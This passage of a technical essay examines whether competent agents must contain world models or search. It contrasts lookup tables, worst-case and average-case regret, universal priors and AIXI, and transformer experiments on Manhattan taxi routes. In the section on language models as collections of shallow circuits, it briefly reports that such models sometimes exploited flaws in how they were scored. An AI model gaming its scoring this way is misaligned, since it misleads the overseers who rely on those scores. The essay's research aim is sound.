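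It is weaker still for policies. The author recommends choosing inputs with varied outputs, because these take more space to store, but a policy with two actions has only two outputs. A table can also avoid storing its inputs by giving each history a fixed position, as the 280-terabyte table does. A million bits would then hold the right action for a million histories. One commenter pointed out that a program could also scramble or shorten the input before looking it up, and suggested counting distinct outputs instead. The author agreed that this would be the relevant limit for ruling out a table anywhere in the program, but it would exclude almost nothing when a policy has only two actions.

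Another commenter doubted that the distinction mattered, since calculating a function is in effect a very good way of compressing its table. The author replied that the two differ on new inputs. If the possible inputs greatly outnumber the bits in the program, a pure table must fail on some of them, but a program that calculates the function need not. Many programs combine the two methods. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a number might extract the digit by arithmetic and look up its square in a ten-row table. The author doesn't count this as a lookup table, because the arithmetic captures something about the function that holds for every input.

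### Altair's two remedies

Altair suggested both a cap on description length and a larger environment class as ways to rule out tables. A larger class can produce histories for which a given table has no row. But if the numbers of steps and possible observations are finite, a larger table can have a row for every history. Adding environments cannot produce a history missing from that table, because 50 binary observations can form only 2^50 sequences, however many environments produce them. The new environments may change which actions are best, but another table of the same size will contain those actions. Only longer runs or richer observations can produce histories that a complete table lacks.

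A cap on size excludes every table larger than the cap. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair notes that too low a cap would leave no policy that performs well, so he sets it at least as high as the description length of some policy that is an agent. If a table's behaviour can be compressed, a shorter policy with the same behaviour may fit under the cap, and the regularity that allowed the compression becomes part of that policy's structure. He also considers letting the environment class grow without limit, which might remove the need for a cap. This could work if the policy stayed the same size while the class grew, but holding the policy's size fixed amounts to a cap.

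A limit on size does not exclude short heuristics such as wall-following, which would fit under almost any limit. A general preference for simplicity may even favour such rules over agents. Flint gives the example of a program that takes over computers through an undisclosed flaw. One reader wanted to dismiss it because hardly any initial state of a computer contains such a program. Flint answered that a person capable of writing the program is much more complicated than the program itself, and so less likely to arise by chance. A limit on size therefore cannot replace a demanding competence premise. The class must be varied enough that short heuristics fail, and the runs must be long enough that tables exceed the limit.

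Wentworth seems to have had something like this in mind. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, he explains that the conjecture is about a probability that approaches 1 as model size or optimisation power grows, and that he framed it this way mainly to allow arguments from compression.

### Reading a world model out of a table

The recovery theorems apply to tables as they do to any other policy, so a table that meets their premise encodes a world model just as a planner does. With 50 trials and a transition probability of 0.3, an optimal table for the diagnostic goals of Richens and colleagues switches from b to a at the threshold k = 15. The number 0.3 doesn't appear in the table, but an examiner can recover it from the switch.

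Richens and colleagues say that they recover the environment's actual dynamics, not the subjective model the agent used to generate its actions, and that they can make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. An agent that is a lookup table has no subjective model to recover. Something, such as a planner, must have supplied the information in the table's rows, but the table itself never uses that information as a model.

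The difference between encoding a model and using one matters when the world changes. If the transition probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, a planner can replace one number and act correctly on every goal. In the table, the switch has to move from 15 to 30, which means rewriting 15 rows for these goals and the affected rows for every other goal that depends on the same transition.

A limit on size can lead a policy to use a world model that it would otherwise only encode, at least for goals like these. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 51 thresholds for each, a table of opening choices takes 102,000 bits. But an optimal policy switches its opening choice only once per transition as the threshold k rises, so a shorter policy could store the 2,000 switching points and compare k with the relevant one. At 6 bits per switching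 point, that takes 12,000 bits plus a short program. Dividing the switching points by 50 gives estimates of the transition probabilities. A policy limited to 20,000 bits could not hold the full table, and the obvious way to fit in the right choices is to store a world model and consult it. Such a policy would still not be searching, because each opening choice takes a single comparison.

### The missing theorem about search

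None of the selection theorems discussed so far proves that a competent agent must use search, whether the premise is worst-case or average-case competence. Richens and colleagues say they draw no conclusion about planning, and the results of Harwood and colleagues and of Nayebi concern only what information a policy or its memory carries.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains, also stops at information. It compares policies that can see the state of the environment with "blind" ones that cannot. If X is the state and A the action, then:

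```
reduction in entropy  ≤  best reduction by any blind policy  +  I(X; A)
```

Here I(X; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action carries about the state. For example, a dial might be equally likely to start in any of eight positions. A blind policy that always turns it by the same amount leaves all eight positions equally likely. Bringing the dial to zero every time removes 3 bits of entropy, so the action must carry 3 bits about the starting position. A policy can do this by turning the dial back by the number shown, without considering any alternatives.

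A limit on size gives some reason to expect more than this. Cifuentes counted 2^4096 goals of depth 3 even for a world with two states and two actions. A policy could not store an action for each goal, so it has to compute what to do after it receives the goal. But that computation need not involve comparing candidate plans. To show that competence implies search, one would have to prove that, for some class of goals, every competent program that is short and fast enough contains a search process. It is notoriously difficult to prove that no efficient program can avoid a particular kind of step.

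Limits on length and running time both seem necessary, because they favour different mechanisms. A commenter on the lookup-table post described a program that can recognise a right answer but can find one only by trying every possibility. Such a program is a crude search process and can be very short, so a limit on length alone may favour brute force. A limit on running time favours tables instead, and *GAZP vs. GLUT* mentions that programmers use tables to save computation while a program is running. Flint observed that a general algorithm for modelling and planning, run on his own computer and connected to real sensors and motors, would be too slow to do anything interesting. The hope must be that when storage is too small for a table and time is too short for brute force, only an efficient search guided by a model will work. Nobody has proved this, and short heuristics would still have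 to be ruled out separately.

### Modelling and planning mixed together

Even if a policy has to model and plan, it might not do so in separate parts. The commenter Flint described an algorithm that keeps adjusting a single plan in the directions that would improve it according to sampled world models, weighting each model by its score. He meant it as a general replacement for any agent that uses gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce error) to form first a world model and then a plan. If the plan converges to the same result, as Flint expects, then for every neatly divided agent there is an undivided one that performs as well, so performance alone cannot imply the division.

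For example, suppose an archer must decide how far to aim to one side to allow for the wind, and wants to minimise the expected squared miss. The evidence gives a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the arrow won't drift and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it will drift 10 centimetres. A divided agent works out these weights, stores them and aims 8 centimetres to the side. An undivided agent starts with an aim of 0 and in each round shifts it by a tenth of the weighted average of the moves the two hypotheses recommend. Its aim goes from 0 to 0.8 centimetres, then to 1.52, and reaches 7.96 after 50 rounds. It never keeps a record of what it believes about the wind.

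Another reader suggested that the algorithm might still do its modelling separately, since it has to find out which world models predict well. This seems fair, because the scores depend on the evidence and not on the plan. Each round therefore contains a recognisable modelling step, and the agent uses models when it chooses. But the algorithm lacks a lasting model that a search process could query, which is what Wentworth asks for. Flint suspected that he could entangle modelling and planning further, until it would be hard to say objectively that the algorithm was forming a world model.

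The undivided agent needs more computation, as Flint acknowledged. Over 50 rounds it computes 100 hypothesis scores, while the divided agent computes two. If the archer has to take 100 different shots in the same wind, the totals are 10,000 and 2. The undivided agent could avoid this repetition by keeping the scores from one shot to the next, but a stored list of hypotheses with their scores is a world model. This gives some support to Flint's suggestion that the most efficient version might have to separate modelling from planning, especially for an agent with many goals in one environment. But the argument covers only one algorithm, and Flint suspected that an explicit model with an explicit search is just one way to organise information for action, the one human engineers happen to have settled on.

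### A table of small programs

A large collection of small programs would fall between a lookup table and an agent with one world model. The LessWrong post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, dated 17 March 2026, proposes that large language models are such collections. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be almost uncontrollable optimisers, pursuing their goals ruthlessly. The actual models did not seem to the author to behave that way, although they sometimes exploited flaws in how they were scored.

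The proposed explanation is that a model contains a huge number of circuits, each a computation with few sequential steps. They share neurons, so the network can hold more circuits than it has neurons. A fast, highly parallel process, like a table lookup, selects the circuits that suit the current input, and one circuit's output can be another's input. The author thinks of the computation for each token (a word or part of a word) as roughly one circuit.

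No language model could be a literal table of replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a large model has perhaps 10^12 parameters. The author guesses that a model of that size holds fewer than 10^15 circuits, so each would have to handle many inputs. The author acknowledges in a footnote that if the number of circuits grows only polynomially with network size, it may not keep up in a world where the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

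The evidence in the post is mostly impressions. The author has watched models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a more complicated strategy. Their misbehaviour looks to the author opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. From this the author speculates that developers could make a model safe by checking nearly all of its circuits and suppressing the bad ones. One reader could not see how a single circuit could be good or bad if it only did something like adding numbers or looking up a fact.

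A more basic objection was that shallow circuits can produce almost any behaviour when combined. Each circuit might be a single logic gate, and enough gates can make up any program, including one that searches. The author answered that a token carries only about ten bits, so a model that passes its work along one token at a time could not easily keep track of a long search. Several readers replied that a language model can also use its internal states from earlier tokens, which hold far more than ten bits. This is also limited, because a later layer can use only what earlier layers computed, and there are only about a hundred layers. The author conceded that long written chains of reasoning allow many more sequential steps, and might make the whole idea moot.

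Another commenter suggested that training might produce such a collection because gradient descent adjusts every weight to improve performance on individual examples, which may favour many local rules over one general method. Evolution instead tests a random mutation over a whole lifetime, so a mechanism that helps in many situations gains a large advantage. Someone else replied that natural selection also mostly produces narrow intelligences.

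If the post is even roughly right, a limit on size forces a policy to compress, but the result may be a vast number of small rules rather than a single model with a planner. One reader pointed out that the two are compatible, since many shallow circuits could together encode a world model. That reader still expected safety training on such a system to work only for inputs like those used in the training.

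## When a guarantee on average is also a guarantee in the worst case

A bound on regret in every environment also bounds average regret under any distribution over environments. Conversely, a policy that meets the bound under every distribution meets it in every environment, because some distributions put all their weight on a single environment. In practice, though, an examiner tests a policy under one distribution, and how much the result reveals about the worst case depends on that distribution.

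### Dividing by the probability

Suppose that environment e has probability p and that a policy's average regret is at most ε. Regret is never negative, so good results elsewhere cannot cancel what e adds to the average:

```
p · regret(π, e)  ≤  average regret  ≤  ε,    so    regret(π, e)  ≤  ε / p
```

With 1,000 equally likely mazes, p is 0.001, and an average bound of ε = 0.01 limits the regret in each maze to 10. Regret never exceeds 1, so this bound does not constrain the regret in any single maze, and the wall-follower passes. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.5 in every maze, the examiner needs ε = 0.0005. A looser bound would not guarantee this, because a policy could be perfect in 999 mazes and have all its regret in the last one.

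The average limits how many mazes a policy can handle badly. If its average regret is ε, the environments where its regret is at least r have a total probability of at most ε/r. An average regret of 0.01 therefore allows a regret of 0.5 or more in at most 20 of the 1,000 mazes, but those can be any 20. Nayebi's guarantee for blocks of tests is weaker for rarely tested blocks because it involves the same division by p.

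With infinitely many environments, each may have probability zero. Average regret then limits the regret in a single environment only if similar environments produce similar regret. Suppose the environments differ in one number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and changing this number by x changes the regret by at most x. A policy with regret r at one value must also have some regret at nearby values, so its average regret is at least r²/2. An average regret of 0.005 therefore guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 everywhere. The assumption that small changes in the environment change regret only slightly may be reasonable for a controller whose heater varies slightly in strength, but it fails for mazes, where removing one block of wall can raise the wall-follower's regret from 0 to 1.

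### Two doors

An agent has to go through one of two doors that it cannot tell apart. One leads to the goal and the other to a fatal drop. In each of the two possible environments, some policy always succeeds, so the agent's regret is its probability of choosing the fatal door. If it goes left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the left door is safe and q when the right door is safe. These two regrets add up to 1, so no policy has a worst-case regret below 0.5. Tossing a fair coin achieves 0.5.

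Now suppose the left door is safe with probability 0.99. An agent that always goes left, without observing or remembering anything, has an average regret of 0.01 but a worst-case regret of 1.

We can also derive the limit of 0.5 from an average. If each door is equally likely to be safe, both deterministic policies have an average regret of 0.5. A randomised policy is a mixture of these two, so its average regret is also 0.5, and its worst-case regret cannot be lower than its average. The general form of this argument is Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao applied to randomised algorithms in 1977. Under any distribution, the average regret of the best deterministic policy is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every randomised policy.

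By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, some distribution makes this bound exact. If there are finitely many environments and deterministic policies, then:

```
min over randomised π of [ max over e of regret(π, e) ]
   =  max over D of [ min over deterministic π of (mean regret of π for e drawn from D) ]
```

A distribution D that achieves the maximum is called least favourable. For the two doors, it gives each environment a probability of one half. (For infinite classes, the theorem needs further conditions, such as compactness, which roughly means that finitely many cases can approximate all the others.)

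The least favourable distribution may give a lot of weight to environments that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a walker has only two rules to choose from. One is wall-following, and the other is to wander at random, which reaches the goal in time in 60% of ordinary mazes and in 80% of island mazes, where there is more open floor. The regrets are:

| | Ordinary maze | Island maze |
|---|---|---|
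| Wall-following | 0 | 1 |
| Random wandering | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A walker who follows walls with probability 1/6 and wanders with probability 5/6 has a regret of 1/3 in both kinds of maze. No mixture can do better, because if island mazes make up a third of all draws, instead of the 1% in the original class, each rule has an average regret of 1/3.

### Equal values, different policies

The minimax theorem shows that the best achievable scores on the two standards are equal, but not that the same policies achieve them. When each door is equally likely to be safe, always going left has the lowest possible average regret, 0.5, but a worst-case regret of 1. Similarly, the wall-follower has the best possible average under the least favourable mixture of mazes but fails completely on islands. So even with the least favourable distribution, an averaged premise allows policies that the worst-case premise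 with the same bound excludes. Any structure that follows from the averaged premise also follows from the worst-case one, but the reverse need not be true.

The equality also depends on randomisation. If the agent at the doors has to be deterministic, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem, its best worst-case regret is 1. The equality can also fail if the agent's size is limited. A walker who mixes two rules has to store both, and if there is room for only one, the best choice is to wander, which raises the worst-case regret from 1/3 to 0.4.

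### Preparing for an unknown task

Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, a preprint dated November 2026, obtains a similar equality for the information that a system must store. As with Wentworth's gambler, the system sees some evidence and stores a summary before it learns its task. Regret is now the expected loss beyond what the system would have suffered with all the evidence still available. Let R(D) be the smallest amount of information about the evidence that keeps regret within D on every task. Under compactness and feasibility conditions, Soltanalian proves that:

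```
R(D)  =  max over β, λ of [ min over summaries of ( information + β · average regret under λ )  −  β·D ]
```

Here λ is a distribution over tasks, and β can be read as a penalty, in bits, for each unit of regret. The λ that achieves the maximum is a least favourable mixture of tasks. With the right β, a system penalised for its average regret under that mixture would have the same total in bits as one that had to keep its regret within D on every task.

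Suppose the evidence is ten independent fair bits and each task is to report one of them. To keep its error rate at or below 0.01 on every task, a system must store about 9.2 bits of information. But if the examiner asks for the first bit 99% of the time, a system that stores only that bit has an average error of 0.005. If the examiner asks for all ten equally often, a system again needs about 9.2 bits to achieve an average error of 0.01.

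Soltanalian proves a similar result for parity tasks, which ask whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Ten bits have 1,023 such groups. An error rate of 0.1 requires about 7.3 bits, whether the examiner demands it on every task or only on average over all of them. The uniform distribution is least favourable here because re-encoding the ten bits can turn any parity task into any other. Mazes lack this symmetry, since no relabelling turns an ordinary maze into an island maze.

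A system can meet an error bound on every task and still lack relevant information, because the error on each task is an average over possible worlds. Soltanalian shows this with a family of tasks. Suppose the evidence is a fair bit B and a random integer J between 1 and 1,024. The correct answer to task j is B, unless J = j, in which case it is reversed. A system that stores only B is wrong on task j only when J = j, so its error is below 0.001 on every task, although it has kept none of the ten bits of information in J. A policy can similarly ignore a rare transition and still have low regret on every goal of moderate depth.

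Testing for the worst case may not take many tasks. Soltanalian shows that some least favourable mixture contains at most k(k + 1)/2 + 1 tasks when the hidden state is k numbers with Gaussian uncertainty and tasks are scored by squared error. With k = 10, that is 56 tasks, even if there are infinitely many to choose from.

One way to approximate such a mixture is to find the task that the current design handles worst, adjust the design to reduce its loss on that task, and repeat. The average of the tasks found gives a lower limit on the best achievable worst-task loss, and the average of the designs gives an upper limit. If each search finds the exact worst task, the gap between these limits shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, the same rate as in the bound on Hedge's regret per round. But Soltanalian warns that the search in each round may be hard when the tasks are nonlinear.

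The expected loss can also depend on whether the examiner chooses a task before or after seeing the trained system. In one of Soltanalian's models, each task tests half the dimensions of the system's output, and choosing afterwards can at most double the expected loss. If each task tested a tenth of the dimensions, choosing afterwards could multiply the loss by up to ten.

### When no policy qualifies

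A worst-case premise can be so strict that nothing satisfies it. In the two-door example, no policy has a regret of at most 0.1 in both environments. Any claim about all policies that meet this standard is therefore vacuously true, including the claim that they all contain a world model and the claim that none of them do. A theorem with this premise would be valid but would give no information about the structure of any agent.

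The problem gets worse as the class gets broader. If only one of ten doors is safe, the best worst-case regret is 0.9. If the agent has to pass ten pairs of doors in a row, with no clue at any of them, the best guaranteed chance of survival is 1 in 1,024, which is a regret of about 0.999. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, even a tolerance of 0.9 yielded a rough estimate of a transition probability, but with ten pairs of doors it would exclude every policy. This happens because the class contains environments that look the same but require different actions, and because an agent that picks a wrong door can't go back and try another.

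*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which learning from experience is fatal. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, but anyone who answers "Yes" in the 13th round is shot. An intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by then, while someone too dim to notice the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward agents, at least on average, for actions that could be expected to succeed, even though they sometimes fail. Under a worst-case test, the 13th round would count against the intelligent player.

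*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews several standards of optimality for the class of all computable environments. No policy can approach the best possible performance in every environment over time, but every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. This is because, for each policy, one can construct environments that reward its choices and punish any departure from them. Neither standard distinguishes one policy from another, so neither implies anything about structure.

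One achievable standard in between requires the agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance to shrink to zero over time. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap. The standard compares the agent at each step with the best it could still do from its current position, and in a trap where every action is equally bad, the agent is always doing as well as it can. One known policy that meets the standard also requires the agent to explore in ways the agent knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

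Theorems about world models avoid these difficulties through their assumptions. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the environment is fixed and the agent knows its goal, so some policy is optimal for every goal and meets the premise even with a tolerance of 0. Every state is also reachable from every other, which rules out fatal drops. Nayebi makes the same reachability assumption for fully observed environments, to exclude regions that an agent could never leave or never reach.

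Giving the agent some evidence also makes the worst-case premise informative about its policy again. Suppose a sign points to the safe door 90% of the time, whichever door that is. An agent that follows the sign has a regret of 0.1 in both environments. To keep its regret within 0.2 in both, an agent must be at least 75 percentage points more likely to go left when the sign points left than when it points right, so its policy must use the sign.

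An average-case premise may instead favour ignoring the sign. If the left door is safe with probability 0.99, a sign that points right is 11 times as likely to be wrong as correct, so the best policy on average is to ignore it. An agent that follows the sign has an average regret of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for one that always goes left. A test that allows an average regret of up to 0.05 would therefore pass the agent that ignores the sign and fail the one that follows it.

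Alternatively, we could change the benchmark. Soltanalian compares a system with the best that anyone could do using the same evidence, so a system that keeps all its evidence can always have a regret of 0, and the premise is not empty. But at the two unmarked doors with even odds, nobody could do better than one half, so every policy has a regret of 0 and the premise excludes none of them.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

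If an averaged premise depends so much on the distribution, perhaps we should look for a distribution that is suitable in general. Altair's suggestion of weighting environments by simplicity has a well-known precedent in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence:

```
intelligence of π  =  Σ over environments e of  2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e)
```

V is the policy's expected total reward, which is at most 1. K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal computer. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want agents to score higher if they apply Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations.

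By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It plays only chess, and chess has little weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random 10% of the time.

Structure raises an agent's score somewhat on their measure, because such a table is not enough in some simple environments. In one, the agent is rewarded for doing the opposite of what it did last, so it has to remember its previous action. In another, a playground slide, it has to give up a small reward for climbing to get a larger one on the way down, so looking two steps ahead helps.

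Outside the simplest environments, however, the weights are tiny. An environment with K = 20 has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. With an average regret of 0.01, the ε/p conversion gives a bound of about 10,000 on the regret there, which is too large to constrain it. An average regret of 0.01 constrains the regret in an individual environment only if K is at most 6. A single character of ordinary program code takes eight bits, so hardly anything we would recognise as an environment is that simple.

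If the class includes traps, tightening the bound helps only up to a point. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent's first action takes it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment that is about as simple. As at the two doors, a policy's regrets in the two environments add up to at least 1, so if both have a weight of at least w, every policy has an average regret of at least w. No policy can meet a bound below w, so the ε/p conversion is uninformative for environments with a weight of w or less. If the distribution includes simple traps, a satisfiable bound on average regret therefore guarantees nothing about any individual environment more complex than those traps.

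### A theorem about running time

A classic result seems more promising. In *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, Li and Vitanyi (1992) prove that under the same kind of weighting, applied to an algorithm's inputs, the average running time on inputs of a given length is within a constant factor of the worst. Quicksort, for example, takes on the order of n·log n steps on average to sort a list of n items if all lists are equally likely, but typically on the order of n² steps if the list is already sorted or nearly so. Such lists are easy to describe, so the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight, and the average rises to the order of n².

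The proof uses a program that runs the algorithm on every input of a given length and outputs the first one that takes the longest. This program is a short description of that input, so the input has at least a fraction 1/c of the total weight of inputs of that length, where c depends on the algorithm but not on the length. The worst running time is then at most c times the average, by the same division as in the ε/p conversion, with p = 1/c.

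This argument also works for regret, provided a program can calculate it. The first maze of a given size where wall-following fails has a short description, because wall-following is a short program. However large the mazes become, the universal distribution gives at least a fixed share of its weight to a maze where wall-following fails. Under a uniform distribution, each maze's share shrinks towards zero as the number of possible mazes grows.

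The constant factor matters much more for regret than for running time. Running time can grow without limit, and a constant factor doesn't change how fast it grows. But regret never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless average regret is below 1/c. If describing the worst maze takes 500 bits, c is about 2^500, and no feasible test could measure an average regret small enough to rule out total failure on that maze.

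Nobody can calculate the exact weights either, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version that limits how long the programs may run. Under assumptions about the hardness of certain problems, the paper shows that this version is universal among the distributions that an efficient program can sample from.

### Which computer?

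The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. Switching to another one changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This is fairly harmless when predicting a sequence, because K limits the total number of wrong predictions and the switch raises that limit by at most a fixed number. It can matter more for an agent that acts, because a single mistake can be irreversible.

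Leike and Hutter show how badly a poor choice of weights can affect AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises Legg and Hutter's measure. They pick any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and give most of the weight to an environment that looks normal until the agent departs from the policy, then gives no reward from then on. Suppose this environment has ten times the weight of all the ordinary environments together. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the ordinary environments would give full reward. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. It never learns whether it is in this environment, because it sees the same things either way while it follows the policy.

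An AIXI that uses one computer can therefore score almost as low as possible on an intelligence measure that uses another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score under some choice of computer.

The same trick works on an averaged competence premise. An examiner could give 99% of the weight to a single loop-free maze and share the rest among all computable environments according to their simplicity. This is still a universal distribution because every computable environment has some weight. Wall-following has an average regret of at most 0.01 under this distribution.

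Requiring short translation programs, in both directions, between the chosen computer and some standard one would not exclude all such distributions. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the computer that makes AIXI obey a particular policy needs only about four extra bits to run the standard computer's programs. The translation in the other direction has to describe that policy, which takes few bits if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that somebody still has to choose the standard computer, so the same problem arises there.

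Even if everyone agreed on a computer, a lookup table could still score well. Leike and Hutter give later rewards less weight, so a table needs to cover only the early steps. If each step counts for 5% less than the one before, a table that copies AIXI's first 90 steps and then repeats a single action forever scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

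## What trained systems show when average and worst-case performance differ

Trained systems often do well on average and badly in the worst case, so examining what they have learned can help show which standard of competence is the better guide to internal structure. Most of the evidence comes from games and small artificial worlds, where researchers know the true rules and can compare them with what a system has learned.

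### Recovering a model from agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested their recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, with ten agents for each record length from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each diagnostic goal offered a choice between a run of arrivals at some state and a run of misses, and the maximum goal depth ranged from 10 to 600.

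The agents had a regret of 1 on some goals at every depth and for every length of training. This could happen if an action leads to a particular state 5% of the time, but the agent never saw it do so during training. Given a choice between betting that one try will reach the state and betting that 200 tries in a row will miss it, the agent will bet on the misses, which it considers certain. Its real chance of winning is about 0.00004, compared with 0.05 for the other bet, so its regret is above 0.999.

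All these agents had a worst-case regret of 1, so the worst-case theorem cannot distinguish one trained on 500 steps from one trained on 10,000, but their average performance did differ. Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth at which each agent's mean regret stayed at or below 0.04, and compared it with the mean error in the recovered transition probabilities. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, so an agent that was competent at four times the depth had about half the error. The bound in the worst-case theorem scales with depth in the same way.

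Asking the same agent about deeper goals helped much less. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with depth 50, but it never went below 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, it never went below 0.155. These limits are close to the errors expected in the agents' own models. An agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average in 10,000 random steps, and about five times in 500. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities gives an average error of about 0.03 from 100 trials and about 0.13 from five. Deeper goals seem to let the examiner recover the agent's model more precisely, until the only remaining errors are those in the model itself.

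This is evidence for the averaged premise. All these agents would fail any worst-case test, yet their choices revealed a model whose accuracy improved with their average performance, as we would expect from Nayebi's theorem.

But the experiment cannot show that competence requires a model, because these agents were built with one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities and then computed the best policy for its estimates. None could have succeeded with a narrow heuristic, and the random environment contained few regularities that a heuristic might exploit. Their planning was also exact, so all their regret came from errors in the model, whereas a trained network may fail for other reasons. The mean regret also covered only the diagnostic goals, which were designed to reveal transition probabilities. For the averaged premise to be convincing, we would need similar results from systems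 that were not given a model, and on more ordinary tasks.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied such systems in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a sequence containing an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next item without ever seeing a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks.

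The networks produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time for new pairs of origins and destinations. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. This is excellent performance under a premise of average-case competence.

However, a high rate of legal moves can be easy to achieve. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A player who picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To find out whether a player knows how full the columns are, one has to look further ahead than the next move.

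The researchers therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations. The first compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The second test compares routes to different intersections and measures whether the network recognises the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.20, and the one trained on random walks scored 1.00.

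Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when they could not otherwise fit a route to the map. The random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. Random errors could not account for this, because when the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

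Finally, they introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with another legal one, always leaving the destination within reach. A random detour used any legal direction, while an adversarial detour used the one that the network considered least likely. The adversarial version is a simple adaptive adversary, since its moves depend on the network's own predictions at each step. The table shows the fraction of routes that remained valid:

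| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Whether the detours were hostile made almost no difference for the network trained on shortest routes. A typical route in its training data had nearly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of such routes would have no detour. A similar fraction of routes remained valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route. A worst-case test isn't needed to find this weakness, since an averaged test that included routes with occasional detours would find it too.

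The random-walk network was much more robust, and only very frequent detours substantially reduced its performance. The adversary's choice of detour mattered only for this network, reducing the valid fraction from 0.74 to 0.51 at the highest detour rate.

### A faithful map that the network loses its place on

From these results, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the random-walk network. They examined its internal activations instead of its routes and found a representation of almost every intersection. From these representations, they could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. A separate decoder, given the current activations and a legal move, predicted the correct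 next intersection 89% of the time.

A decoder may find information that the network never uses, so Beckmann and colleagues also altered the representations. In 200 cases where a taxi was one move from its destination, they changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction. The network then chose the move that would have been right from the false position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the change, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers inserted the representation of a random intersection.

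So the network seems to use its map, at least to decide which moves are legal. It chooses among them using what the researchers call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to the destination. Without the compass, more than 99% of the network's moves were still legal, but it reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%. This falls short of the search process Wentworth asks for. A walker who can see which streets are open and roughly where the destination lies doesn't have to compare whole routes, and Beckmann and colleagues report no mechanism in the network that does so.

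The network's routes implied such a strange map because the network sometimes loses track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation between them lies in only 244, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the representation of another intersection can become stronger, and the network then makes a move that would be legal there.

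The failures happen mostly in situations that were rare in training. The median distance between origin and destination was 32 moves on the test routes, compared with 9 in training. Positions where the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test positions, but 57% of the failures. This clustering may explain why random corruption at the same rate gave a much better map.

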